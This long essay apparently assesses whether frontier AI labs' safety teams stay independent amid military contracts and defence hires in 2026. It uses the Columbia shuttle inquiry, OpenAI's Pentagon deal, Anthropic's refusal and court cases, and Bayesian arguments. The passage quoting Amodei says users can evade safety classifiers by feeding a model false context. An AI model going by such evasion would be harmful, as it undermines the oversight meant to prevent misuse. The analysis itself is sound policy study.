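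Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the dangers METR was worried about (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). Both reasons may be sincere, but either one would lead to the same redactions, so an outsider can't tell how much each mattered.

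Earlier in the year, METR had studied the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Anthropic was in both studies, and the heavily redacted one was about how the company speeds up research. The subject's value to competitors probably explains the difference better than any change in the company's attitude to disclosure. An assessor who counted only redactions would have concluded that Anthropic had become much more secretive within eight months.

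### A checklist

The right-hand column shows the position in late 2026.

| Question | A good answer | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Do safety reports cover government models? | Results for each version, beside those for the public model | Anthropic has published a short assessment of one version |
| Do incidents in classified use reach an outside body? | A cleared body that doesn't depend on the customer receives them | No lab seems to have described such an arrangement |
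| May staff speak to regulators? | A written rule names the channels, including those for cleared staff | California protects some safety staff, but its law doesn't cover sharing secrets |
| Does the lab say what it withheld? | It lists the gaps and lets a reviewer say whether they matter | METR does this for the labs it reviews |

Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* includes an alignment assessment of the Claude Sonnet 4.5 version of Claude Gov, its model for national security customers. This is better than the 2025 announcement, which offered only an assurance, but the assessment is about a page long and Anthropic carried it out itself. The misalignment chapter of the August 2026 *Risk Report* covers all of Anthropic's models except Mythos 5 and one called Model 2 in about a page, which leaves little room for a government version. There seem to be no comparable public assessments of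 the versions that OpenAI, Google and SpaceX supply to classified networks.

The second question has the weakest answer. The military customer may know about a failure, but it is not an outside body and has its own reasons to keep quiet. An inspector general or a congressional committee would be better, if someone told them about the failure. Labs could also publish the number of serious incidents in classified use without describing any of them. The government might refuse, since even that number can reveal something about how much it uses a model, but the lab could still say that it had asked.

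Staff at the labs can and do speak out about unclassified work. thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* recounts that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and said publicly that the companies weren't being nearly careful enough. But he gave up his job, so his example doesn't show that current staff feel free to talk. An employee with a security clearance could have made the same general argument, but without any classified examples, and might have needed the government's approval before publishing it.

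Military work has not stopped Anthropic from disclosing embarrassing failures in its other work. Its August report revealed that the company had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months while its bioweapon filters were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. By then Claude had been in use on classified networks for well over a year. If defence ties had made the whole company secretive, it would probably have hidden a failure like this. The disclosure is much weaker evidence of how Anthropic would handle a failure on a classified network, because someone else would decide whether to publish it.

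## Judging whether safety teams are still independent

An independent safety team can stop a lab from releasing a model with a dangerous fault, rather than only report the fault. Defence hires could weaken that independence if they side with the customer, or strengthen it if they come from places where safety engineers had the authority to stop a rocket launch. To detect either effect, an assessor needs a standard that doesn't come from the labs.

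### What the Columbia inquiry asked of NASA

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit the left wing during launch. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

In its first briefings, NASA told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the slightest sign of trouble. But the board found that when engineers assessing the foam strike asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, managers refused. The engineers then had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that might have shown it. The board argued that in a healthy organisation, the managers would have had to prove that it was safe. Safety staff attended the important meetings but mostly kept quiet.

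Part of the problem was that each NASA programme decided how much safety work to "buy" from the agency's safety offices, so the people who checked the shuttle depended on the shuttle's budget. One manager in Houston held four overlapping roles and was supposed to give an independent assessment of his own activities. After the Challenger accident in 1986, a presidential commission had already told NASA to set up an independent safety office. NASA set one up but left much of the funding with the programmes, and government auditors were still complaining about that arrangement in 1990.

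The board recommended a technical authority that would set the engineering standards, have sole power to waive them, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have "no connection to or responsibility for schedule or program cost". Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board, said, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins" (quoted by the aviation journalist Warwick).

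Safety staff can be independent in this sense without moving to a separate office to write reports. NASA's system safety engineers worked apart from the other engineers, and the board thought this gave them too little influence on designs. A lab could make the same mistake by taking its safety team out of the research group. The team would answer to different managers but might no longer know what the researchers were building.

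All three organisations that the board held up as examples did military work. Two were Navy programmes, one for reactors and one for preventing flooding in submarines. The third was the Aerospace Corporation, which checks rockets for the Air Force and has no launch schedule or budget to protect. The board reported a failure rate of 2.9% for Air Force launches and 14.6% for commercial ones, although the comparison doesn't account for differences between the rockets. So some defence engineers, though probably few from software companies like Palantir, have worked under stricter independent checks than any frontier lab is known to have.

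### Five questions for a lab

An assessor can turn the Columbia findings into yes-or-no questions about a safety team's powers. A "yes" should require an example of someone using the power, because NASA would have answered "yes" to several of these questions on paper.

| Question | NASA's shuttle programme in 2003 | What is known about OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone who doesn't gain from a release stop it? | No. The programme could waive technical requirements itself | OpenAI: yes on paper, through a board committee. Anthropic: no under its 2025 policy, which left the decision to two senior executives |
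| Does someone other than the product's managers set the safety team's budget and pay? | No. The programme paid for its own safety checks | Neither has published enough to tell |
| Does the team see every deployment? | No. Managers refused the request for pictures | OpenAI: only through researchers with clearances. Anthropic: apparently not when Palantir ran the system |
| Can the team reach the board or outsiders without permission? | Engineers' emails about the foam didn't reach the managers running the mission | Partly. California requires an anonymous channel whose reports go to directors |
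| Do people who object keep their jobs and influence? | Few safety staff objected | Mixed |

In 2002, a task force advising NASA suggested giving an independent safety body one of three "keys" needed for each launch. The Columbia board didn't think this was a perfect solution but agreed that a safety body should be able to halt a launch. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, but it doesn't seem to have disclosed whether its safety staff made that decision or only recommended it to an executive who could have ignored them.

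A lab's safety budget consists largely of computing power. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control far more capable AI. Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never received it. OpenAI dissolved the team that May, seven months before its partnership with Anduril, so a military customer is an unlikely explanation. Bob McGrew, the Palantir veteran, was a senior research manager at the time, but no public evidence shows what part he played, if any.

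Pay is harder to separate from the product at AI labs than it was at NASA, because labs pay many of their staff partly in shares. A safety researcher who delays a profitable model may therefore lose money. Shareholders also lose money if a model causes a disaster, but a delay costs money now and the disaster may never happen. By the Columbia standard, any safety team paid partly in shares has a connection to the schedule, whoever else the lab hires.

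### OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War

On 27 February 2026, hours after Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon collapsed, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the classified networks of the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes a few paragraphs of the contract and describes the rest. OpenAI has said it can't publish the full text because the contract covers a classified system, according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026).

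The quoted paragraphs let the department use the models for "all lawful purposes". They forbid using the models to direct autonomous weapons independently, but only where law, regulation or the department's own policy requires human control. OpenAI argues that the contract refers to these laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so later changes wouldn't loosen it. Charles Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought this was roughly right for the surveillance laws. On weapons, he pointed out that the department can change its own policies at any time and that the published wording doesn't bind it to the current ones.

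If the contractual limits are soft, more depends on what OpenAI's own staff can see and do. The company described three arrangements that bear on this:

- **Cloud-only deployment.** The models run on servers and not on devices such as drones. OpenAI never hands over a copy that it can't update or withdraw.
- **Control of its own safeguards.** OpenAI has "full discretion" over its safety stack, meaning the filters and other protections around a model. These include classifiers, which are programs that check requests and block those that seem to cross a limit.
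- **Cleared staff.** Forward-deployed engineers with security clearances will help the government, "with cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop".

Cloud-only deployment does strengthen independence, because a lab that still runs the model can act on an objection. OpenAI's further claim, that it rules out fully autonomous weapons because they would need a model on the device, is less convincing. A model on a distant server can still recommend targets, as Claude may have done in Iran, and its influence then depends on how carefully a person checks the recommendation.

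Control of the safeguards matters because records Biddle obtained show that the Pentagon had already asked OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates" under an earlier contract. OpenAI says the phrase was not in the signed version, according to Direct Message News' *The Pentagon asked OpenAI for 'minimal refusal rates' in a $200M contract* (2026). If so, OpenAI either resisted the request or met it in a way the contract didn't mention. Test results for the model the military received would help show which happened.

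### Whether cleared researchers make the safety team more independent

The arrangement for cleared researchers concerns a safety team more directly than any other part of the agreement, but it is also the vaguest part. It appears in OpenAI's description of the deal but not in the contract language OpenAI quoted, so outsiders can't tell whether the researchers have a contractual right to be involved. "In the loop" could mean that they approve sensitive uses in advance, that they read records afterwards, or that somebody calls them when the model misbehaves. OpenAI adds that they will "help improve systems over time", which sounds more like technical support than the power to veto a use.

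Even so, this should let OpenAI's safety team see more than Anthropic's staff could, who reportedly had to ask Palantir whether the military had used Claude in an operation. An OpenAI researcher with a security clearance might already know if the military had used OpenAI's models that way.

But the researcher would know only with the customer's permission, because the government grants the clearance and decides who needs to see what. Suppose a researcher notices that analysts are feeding the model phone location records bought from a data broker. The researcher could raise this with cleared colleagues and perhaps adjust a classifier, but a head of safety without clearance could hear only a vague version. OpenAI's executives could end the contract over a violation, but they might have to decide without knowing the details. And if the department decided that the researcher no longer needed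 access, the published text would not oblige it to accept a replacement.

The arrangement therefore lets the team see more but doesn't make it independent of the customer. OpenAI could fix much of this by also negotiating the right to choose which of its cleared researchers have access, and a requirement that the service pause whenever the government leaves none of them with access. The people who want to keep operating would then bear the burden of proof, as the Columbia board wanted. The military might reasonably refuse, since a pause during a battle could lead to deaths, but a pause requirement that exempted emergencies would still be better than none.

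OpenAI executives said that the company's forward-deployed engineers would help monitor the Pentagon's use of its models, Gizmodo reported. The engineers would then be checking on the customer they help, which is uncomfortably close to the position of the NASA manager who assessed his own activities. An engineer who has spent months earning an officer's trust will find it awkward to report that officer's unit. OpenAI could avoid this by leaving the monitoring to its safety researchers, provided that those researchers don't report to the head of government sales.

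The need for clearances also gives OpenAI a reason to recruit from defence-AI firms and government, because people who already have a clearance can usually start sooner. Hiring an engineer from Palantir or Anduril could be the quickest way to let the safety team see classified work. The only safety staff who could see military uses would then be those most accustomed to military work. They would probably be better than their colleagues at recognising a real violation, but less likely to be shocked by a practice that is routine in the military and that the lab had promised to prevent. OpenAI hasn't published how many cleared safety researchers it has or where they came from.

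### The amendments and "safety theater"

OpenAI amended its Pentagon agreement on 2 March, after its staff and the public protested. The new language bars the intentional use of its system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data the government has bought. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said the original had left "legitimate questions unanswered" about legal forms of surveillance, and that the world shouldn't have to rely on trust in AI labs or intelligence agencies (TechRadar). Some lawyers and employees remained sceptical because words such as "intentional" and "deliberate" might still permit surveillance that the government could call incidental (Financial Times, cited in The Decoder, *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*).

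The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), won't use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. Negotiating one could help the safety team by giving its members another chance to object before the work began. But none of the published amendments concerns the cleared researchers or gives them the power to stop anything.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had meanwhile called such safeguards "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in a memo to his staff that leaked on 4 March. He argued that a model lacks the information to determine whether a human will check its output, whether the data it is analysing concern Americans, or whether somebody bought the data in a questionable way. A user can often get round a refusal by giving the model false information about these things.

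The memo also accused Palantir of misunderstanding what Anthropic wanted. Amodei wrote that Palantir had offered both labs a classifier to block certain uses because it assumed the real problem was unhappy employees, who needed something that "placates them or makes what is happening invisible to them". If this is accurate, it comes close to critics' fear that defence-AI firms will treat safety objections as a problem of staff morale. But the memo gives only one side of a failed negotiation, and Amodei was very angry when he wrote it. A person who knew OpenAI's plans told The Information that OpenAI was not working with Palantir on defence.

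OpenAI had made its main defence before the memo leaked. Katrina Mulligan, its head of national security partnerships, argued that usage policies "are not a guarantee of anything" and that Anthropic had relied on them because its classified models had reduced guardrails. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment and safety at OpenAI, thought people at Anthropic had "unrealistic expectations" of what a contract could do. After the leak, Sam Altman answered only indirectly, saying it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. Amodei apologised for the memo's tone and said it didn't reflect his careful views, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*.

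Each company was largely right about the other's weakness. Amodei's percentages were a guess, but his point about what a model can't know is hard to rebut and applies to any classifier that sees only the text of a request. Mulligan's criticism also fits the evidence, since Anthropic had built models that refused less and later couldn't tell what part Claude had played in the Minab strike. Amodei's argument is a reason for involving people as well as filters, because a cleared researcher could ask where a set of data came from instead of relying on the user's description, as a classifier must.

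It was also too early for anyone to know how good the safeguards were. On the day the memo leaked, Connie LaRossa, who leads OpenAI's policy work on US national security, said that their terms "are still being negotiated". OpenAI had three months to work out the technical mechanisms and the permitted uses. The company had therefore signed before its safety staff could know exactly what they would be protecting. They may still have been able to block the deployment then, but that would have meant breaking or delaying a signed deal with the military.

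### Overseers with defence backgrounds

If a safety team loses an argument with management, it may need to appeal to the board. When Paul Nakasone, the former NSA director, joined OpenAI's board, he also became a member of its Safety and Security Committee. Altman left the committee in September 2024, and OpenAI said the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with its safety concerns.

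Nakasone's background could make the committee better at its job. He probably understands attacks by foreign states better than anyone else on the board, and if he still has a clearance, he could hear about classified problems that other directors can't. But if the NSA asks OpenAI for the new agreement that the March amendment requires, he would be overseeing work for an agency he used to run. He is also a director with some responsibility for the company's commercial success, so the committee wouldn't meet the Columbia standard even if none of its members had worked in defence.

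The committee's power may also not cover military work at all. OpenAI described it as oversight of model launches, and supplying an existing model to a classified network might not count as a launch. It would be useful to ask OpenAI whether the committee reviewed the February agreement before Altman announced it.

Anthropic's equivalent, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, has less direct control, since it can elect directors but can't halt a release by itself. Trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, so on pay they come closer to the Columbia standard than OpenAI's directors do. One trustee, Richard Fontaine, may have a conflict that comes more from relationships than from Anthropic's money, because his think tank needs access to defence officials and has long had defence contractors among its donors.

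Neither body publishes its votes, so outsiders can learn who the members are but not whether Nakasone or Fontaine has ever changed a decision about safety, in either direction. It would help if each body at least published how many releases or contracts it has reviewed, how many it delayed, and whether any member stood aside.

### Resignations and open letters

Public objections from staff are some of the only evidence about a safety team's independence that doesn't come from management. But a resignation shows that someone found a decision unacceptable, not whether the safety team had a fair chance to stop it.

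Caitlin Kalinowski, who oversaw hardware in OpenAI's robotics division, resigned over the agreement on 7 March. She accepted that AI has an important role in national security but objected that OpenAI had announced the deal "without the guardrails defined", according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI's hardware research leader quits after Pentagon deal* (2026). She called this "a governance concern first and foremost". Altman admitted that the deal "was definitely rushed", and LaRossa confirmed that the safeguards weren't settled, which supports her objection. Kalinowski didn't work on the safety team, though, and may not have known what its members had told Altman in private. She had worked on augmented reality at Meta before joining OpenAI, and nothing suggests that she blamed colleagues from defence firms.

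Max Schwarzer, a vice president of research, left OpenAI for Anthropic a few days earlier. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint says that he and Kalinowski both cited values and principles, but the post it quotes from Schwarzer doesn't mention the Pentagon. He wrote that many people he trusted had joined Anthropic, praised the company's "talent, research taste and values", and said he wanted to return to doing research himself. The timing, one day after the amendments, makes a connection plausible. However, researchers were moving from OpenAI to Anthropic long before the agreement, so his departure is weak evidence of the agreement's effect.

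Leo Gao is a more useful case because he works on alignment and criticised the agreement while still employed at OpenAI. On X, he called the additional restrictions "window dressing". There seem to be no reports that OpenAI punished him, which counts slightly in OpenAI's favour. Barak, who also works on alignment, defended the agreement that same weekend, so the safety researchers disagreed about it. An assessor would want to know whether Gao's criticism affected his later work and promotions, which rarely becomes public.

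Quiet departures are harder to interpret. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit papers to take back shares that departing staff had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. OpenAI said it had never carried out the threat, and it dropped the terms after they became public. An increase in public criticism since then could therefore mean that former staff feel freer to speak, not that they have more to complain about.

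Anthropic has also lost safety staff over its own decisions. The Wall Street Journal reported that Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, left in February 2026 partly because the company was changing a long-held safety policy. That dispute concerned Anthropic's general commitments, not its military customers.

Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI objected without resigning by signing an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". It urged both companies not to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Reported signature counts range from more than 200 in Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) to almost a thousand in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Most of the difference probably comes from counting on different days. The letter's page listed 573 current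 employees of Google and 93 of OpenAI on 28 February, according to a screenshot in *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026).

If OpenAI had about 4,500 employees, the 93 who signed made up roughly 2% of its staff. The share at Google was much smaller, because most of its huge workforce has nothing to do with AI. Both shares understate how many employees agreed, since some will have shared the concern but not wanted to sign. Some signatories stayed publicly anonymous, perhaps because they feared for their jobs or simply disliked publicity. An anonymous staff survey could distinguish these motives better than a petition can.

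OpenAI amended its contract within three days of signing, after objections from both staff and customers. Some customers had started a campaign to abandon ChatGPT, and Claude had overtaken it as the most downloaded free app in Apple's store. Management may have been responding to either group or both. In any case, a safety team that can change a contract only after a public outcry doesn't have the authority that the Columbia board had in mind.

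ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use* reports that the later letter against classified military work warned, among other things, that the military could use Google's models for lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance without employees ever finding out. The signatories included more than 20 directors, vice presidents and senior researchers from Google DeepMind. They asked Google to refuse the work, which would also have removed the oversight problem. Google took the work anyway, and doesn't appear to have said which of its safety staff, if any, can see how the military uses its models.

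## Testing whether the hiring caused the change

Google, Meta and OpenAI all allow more military use of their models than they did at the end of 2023. OpenAI and Meta have hired prominent people from defence-AI firms, but Google doesn't seem to have. A lab's rules can therefore loosen for reasons other than hiring, and anyone who attributes the changes at OpenAI or Meta to hiring has to rule out other causes at those labs.

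### Five rival explanations

A lab might loosen its rules to protect revenue, whether or not it has hired people from defence firms such as Palantir. The Pentagon's own contracts are small for a frontier lab, but many of the lab's other customers also work for the Pentagon. In its lawsuit against the department, Anthropic estimated that losing this business would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If revenue is the cause, changes should cluster around bids and renewals, and the lab should also relax rules that banks or hospitals dislike. If defence hires are the cause, the changes should mainly affect rules on military use, and some should occur when no contract is pending.

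**Competition with China.** Shyam Sankar of Palantir argued in 2024 that America was in a "state of undeclared emergency" and had to adopt new technology faster, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. A lab that believed this would probably also hurry its releases and relax its limits on dangerous capabilities, which matter less to a military buyer. But defence-AI firms are some of the loudest advocates of this argument, so their former engineers could bring it to a lab. It would help to know whether the lab's managers were making the argument before those engineers arrived.

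Pressure from the US government, rather than hiring, could explain a change in a lab's safety rules. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, issued a strategy that ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. *When the court said Orwellian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes another line from the strategy: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Every supplier faced this demand at the same time, regardless of whom it had hired. If a lab relaxed its rules for the Pentagon but kept them for allied armed forces, pressure from Washington would be a more likely cause than hiring.

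Dates alone often can't separate these explanations. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office, and Google dropped its pledge on weapons 15 days later.

OpenAI, Meta and Google relaxed their military rules one after another between January 2024 and February 2025, possibly because they were copying each other. If so, a lab should change its rules soon after a competitor announces a change, perhaps in similar words, even if it has hired nobody from a defence firm. A competitor's setback can also create an opportunity, as Anthropic's failed talks with the Pentagon did for OpenAI.

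A lab may hire someone to carry out a decision it has already made. The Pentagon announced its first large contract with OpenAI in June 2025, the month before Joseph Larson joined the company from Anduril. The most useful date is when a lab opened the vacancy, and a job description that already mentioned military customers would suggest that the decision came first. However, someone hired to carry out one decision can still influence the next, so an assessor should test each policy change separately.

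### Which came first at each lab

The table lists the best-documented hires and ties beside the main changes. "None reported" means no senior hire from Palantir, Anduril, Helsing or Scale AI has been widely reported.

| Lab | Defence hires and ties | Policy changes and military deals | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bob McGrew, 2016 to September 2024; Dane Stuckey, October 2024; Joseph Larson, July 2025 | Drops military ban, January 2024; Anduril partnership, December 2024; Pentagon contract, June 2025; classified deal, February 2026 | McGrew arrived long before the ban went, the other two after |
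| Meta | Alexandr Wang and researchers from Scale AI, from June 2025 | Military exception for Llama, November 2024; Anduril partnership, shortly before the Scale deal | Loosening came first |
| Google | None reported | Drops weapons pledge, February 2025; Pentagon contract, July 2025; classified agreement, spring 2026 | Loosening without a known hire |
| xAI | None reported; merger with SpaceX, February 2026 | Pentagon contract, July 2025; classified agreement, spring 2026 | First contract came before the merger |
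| Anthropic | None reported; Palantir partnership, November 2024; advisory council, August 2025 | Pentagon contract, July 2025; offers to drop most military limits, by early 2026; loosens its safety framework and refuses the Pentagon's terms, February 2026 | Ties came first, followed by both loosening and refusal |

Meta made its exception for Llama seven months before Wang arrived, so he can't have caused it from inside the company. OpenAI is harder to judge. Stuckey and Larson joined too late to have influenced the end of its military ban, but either could have influenced the classified deal. Ryan Beiermeister, who later ran the usage policy, had no part in dropping the ban if she joined after January 2024.

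A timeline like this can make a coincidence look like an effect of hiring. If a lab makes two notable defence hires a year, six months apart, every rule change will come within six months of a hire. The assessor should therefore decide in advance how soon after a hire a change must come to count, and include stricter rules as well as looser ones. Nobody credits Larson with OpenAI's two training pauses in the summer and autumn of 2026, for example, though he had been there for a year by then.

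### Anthropic's refusal

If close ties to the defence industry made labs compliant, Anthropic should have been among the first to give in. Palantir had brought Claude onto classified networks, and former defence officials advised the company. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon had also given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, which lets a company support classified projects.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". By January 2026 the military's terms were already looser than those for ordinary customers, and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of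 Americans.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, exchanged emails and draft contract terms with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, from December to March. Amodei made an ordinary safety argument about what the product could do, saying that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers never anticipated when they wrote existing laws. Anthropic's limits on both uses were only contractual, because the company had no way to see the military's prompts or switch off a model once it was in use.

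On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the terms. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one would treat the company as a danger and the other as essential.

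Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, and gave the Pentagon six months to replace Claude. He formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on their draft contract.

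In a memo justifying the designation, Michael complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology during a military operation. He later explained that an executive had made a comment to a software vendor, presumably Palantir. The court record doesn't show whether the executive doubted Claude's abilities or had a moral objection, and Amodei had already told the department that Anthropic didn't object. So the tie to Palantir didn't make Anthropic obedient, but Michael used a question to a business partner as evidence against the company. Staff at other labs may now be more reluctant to ask such questions.

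### Two courts, two causes

Hegseth had used two different laws, so on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The appeals court in Washington, D.C. refused on 8 April to suspend the designation, describing the harm as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

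The two rulings can both stand because the laws differ. The law in the California case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. The law in the D.C. Circuit case covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but said the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation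 of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The courts also disagreed about what had caused the designation. Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, while the majority in Washington attributed the designation to the contract dispute. Both courts considered that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after Anthropic's public criticism. The Washington majority took this as a sign that the criticism hadn't caused the break. Lin thought it showed that officials could accept Anthropic's position in private but objected to its speaking out. The judges had emails, sworn statements and the officials' own posts, which is much more evidence than someone trying to explain a policy change at a lab will usually have.

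Anthropic asked the full Washington court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government urged it on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would rehear the case because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The California ruling remains in force, so the surviving ban covers work for the Pentagon but not for the rest of the government.

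### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

The Pentagon found other suppliers but missed Hegseth's six-month deadline. ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). In September, officials were planning to move all classified work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A department spokesperson has since confirmed that the Pentagon no longer uses Anthropic's products (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*).

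Sankar said on 11 October that the Pentagon had replaced Claude with no operational impact. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the new models come from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. But Palantir sells the ability to switch between models, so Sankar had a reason to make the switch sound easy. The BBC's sources said the military was still using Claude in Palantir's Maven system, including for operations against Iran, a week before the Pentagon confirmed that it had stopped (TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*). Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told the BBC that the delay showed how hard it is to remove such a system once the military has built it in.

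Government pressure was not consistent either. In April, while the Pentagon was defending the ban in court, White House officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. In September a senior Pentagon official had to reaffirm the blacklist after comments by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary (Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

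### What the refusal says about hiring

Anthropic's refusal is good evidence against the claim that business ties and well-connected advisers are enough to make a lab obey the military. It is weaker evidence about hiring, because Anthropic has no widely reported executives from defence-AI firms. The lack of such hires is probably not enough to explain the refusal, since Google and xAI don't seem to have any either, and both accepted the Pentagon's terms.

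Anthropic's ties may still have had some effect, since the company gave up most of its military restrictions before it refused to go further. Pressure and revenue could also explain those concessions. The refusal may have helped Anthropic keep its researchers, although the company says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business (CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). According to Mint, Amodei said that Anthropic lost only two employees to Meta in 2025, when Meta was offering some researchers hundreds of millions of dollars, and that OpenAI lost "several dozen". He credited the company's mission, and accepting the Pentagon's terms might have damaged that mission.

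### How much a loosening after a hire proves

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. To take an example with invented numbers, suppose an assessor thinks there is a 30% chance that defence hires influence a lab's policies. The lab then makes such a hire and loosens a rule. The assessor would expect this 80% of the time if hires matter, but 60% of the time even if they don't, because other pressures can also lead the lab to loosen rules.

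- Hires matter and the lab loosens a rule: 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24
- Hires don't matter and the lab loosens it anyway: 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42
- Updated belief that hires matter: 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.42) ≈ 0.36

The belief has risen only from 30% to 36%, although a news report about the same events might sound damning.

Suppose instead that the assessor starts with a 30% probability that hires matter, then finds a document showing that the newcomer drafted the change. Such a document might turn up only 30% of the time if hires matter, since most influence leaves no clear trace, and 2% of the time if they don't.

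- Hires matter and the document exists: 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09
- Hires don't matter and it exists anyway: 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014
- Updated belief that hires matter: 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.014) ≈ 0.87

The document is much stronger evidence than the loosening that hires matter. The document is 15 times as likely if hires matter than if they don't, while the loosening is only a third more likely.

The 2% is the weakest estimate here, because a lab that has already decided to work with the military may ask the person who knows the Pentagon best to draft the policy. If the true figure is 15%, the document raises the belief only to 46%. The assessor therefore also needs to know whether management had decided before the newcomer started writing.

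A new hire may also draft stricter rules. Caroline Zier, once deputy chief of staff to the defence secretary, leads OpenAI's national security strategic initiatives and, according to a Broadband Breakfast headline, its limits on military AI (*Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). In July 2026 OpenAI published principles under which its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The article doesn't establish that Zier wrote them, and she came from government rather than a defence-AI firm.

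If the assessor has full access to the lab's files and finds no such document, the belief should fall from 30% to about 23%. An outsider who hasn't seen the files learns almost nothing from not finding one.

### Why comparing five labs can't settle it

Comparing labs with and without defence hires may avoid the problems of a single case. Suppose that, of five labs, OpenAI and Meta count as the two that hired from defence-AI firms, and that they loosened their rules more than the other three. A permutation test calculates how often a result at least this strong would appear if the label "hired from defence" were assigned at random. That proportion is the p-value, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

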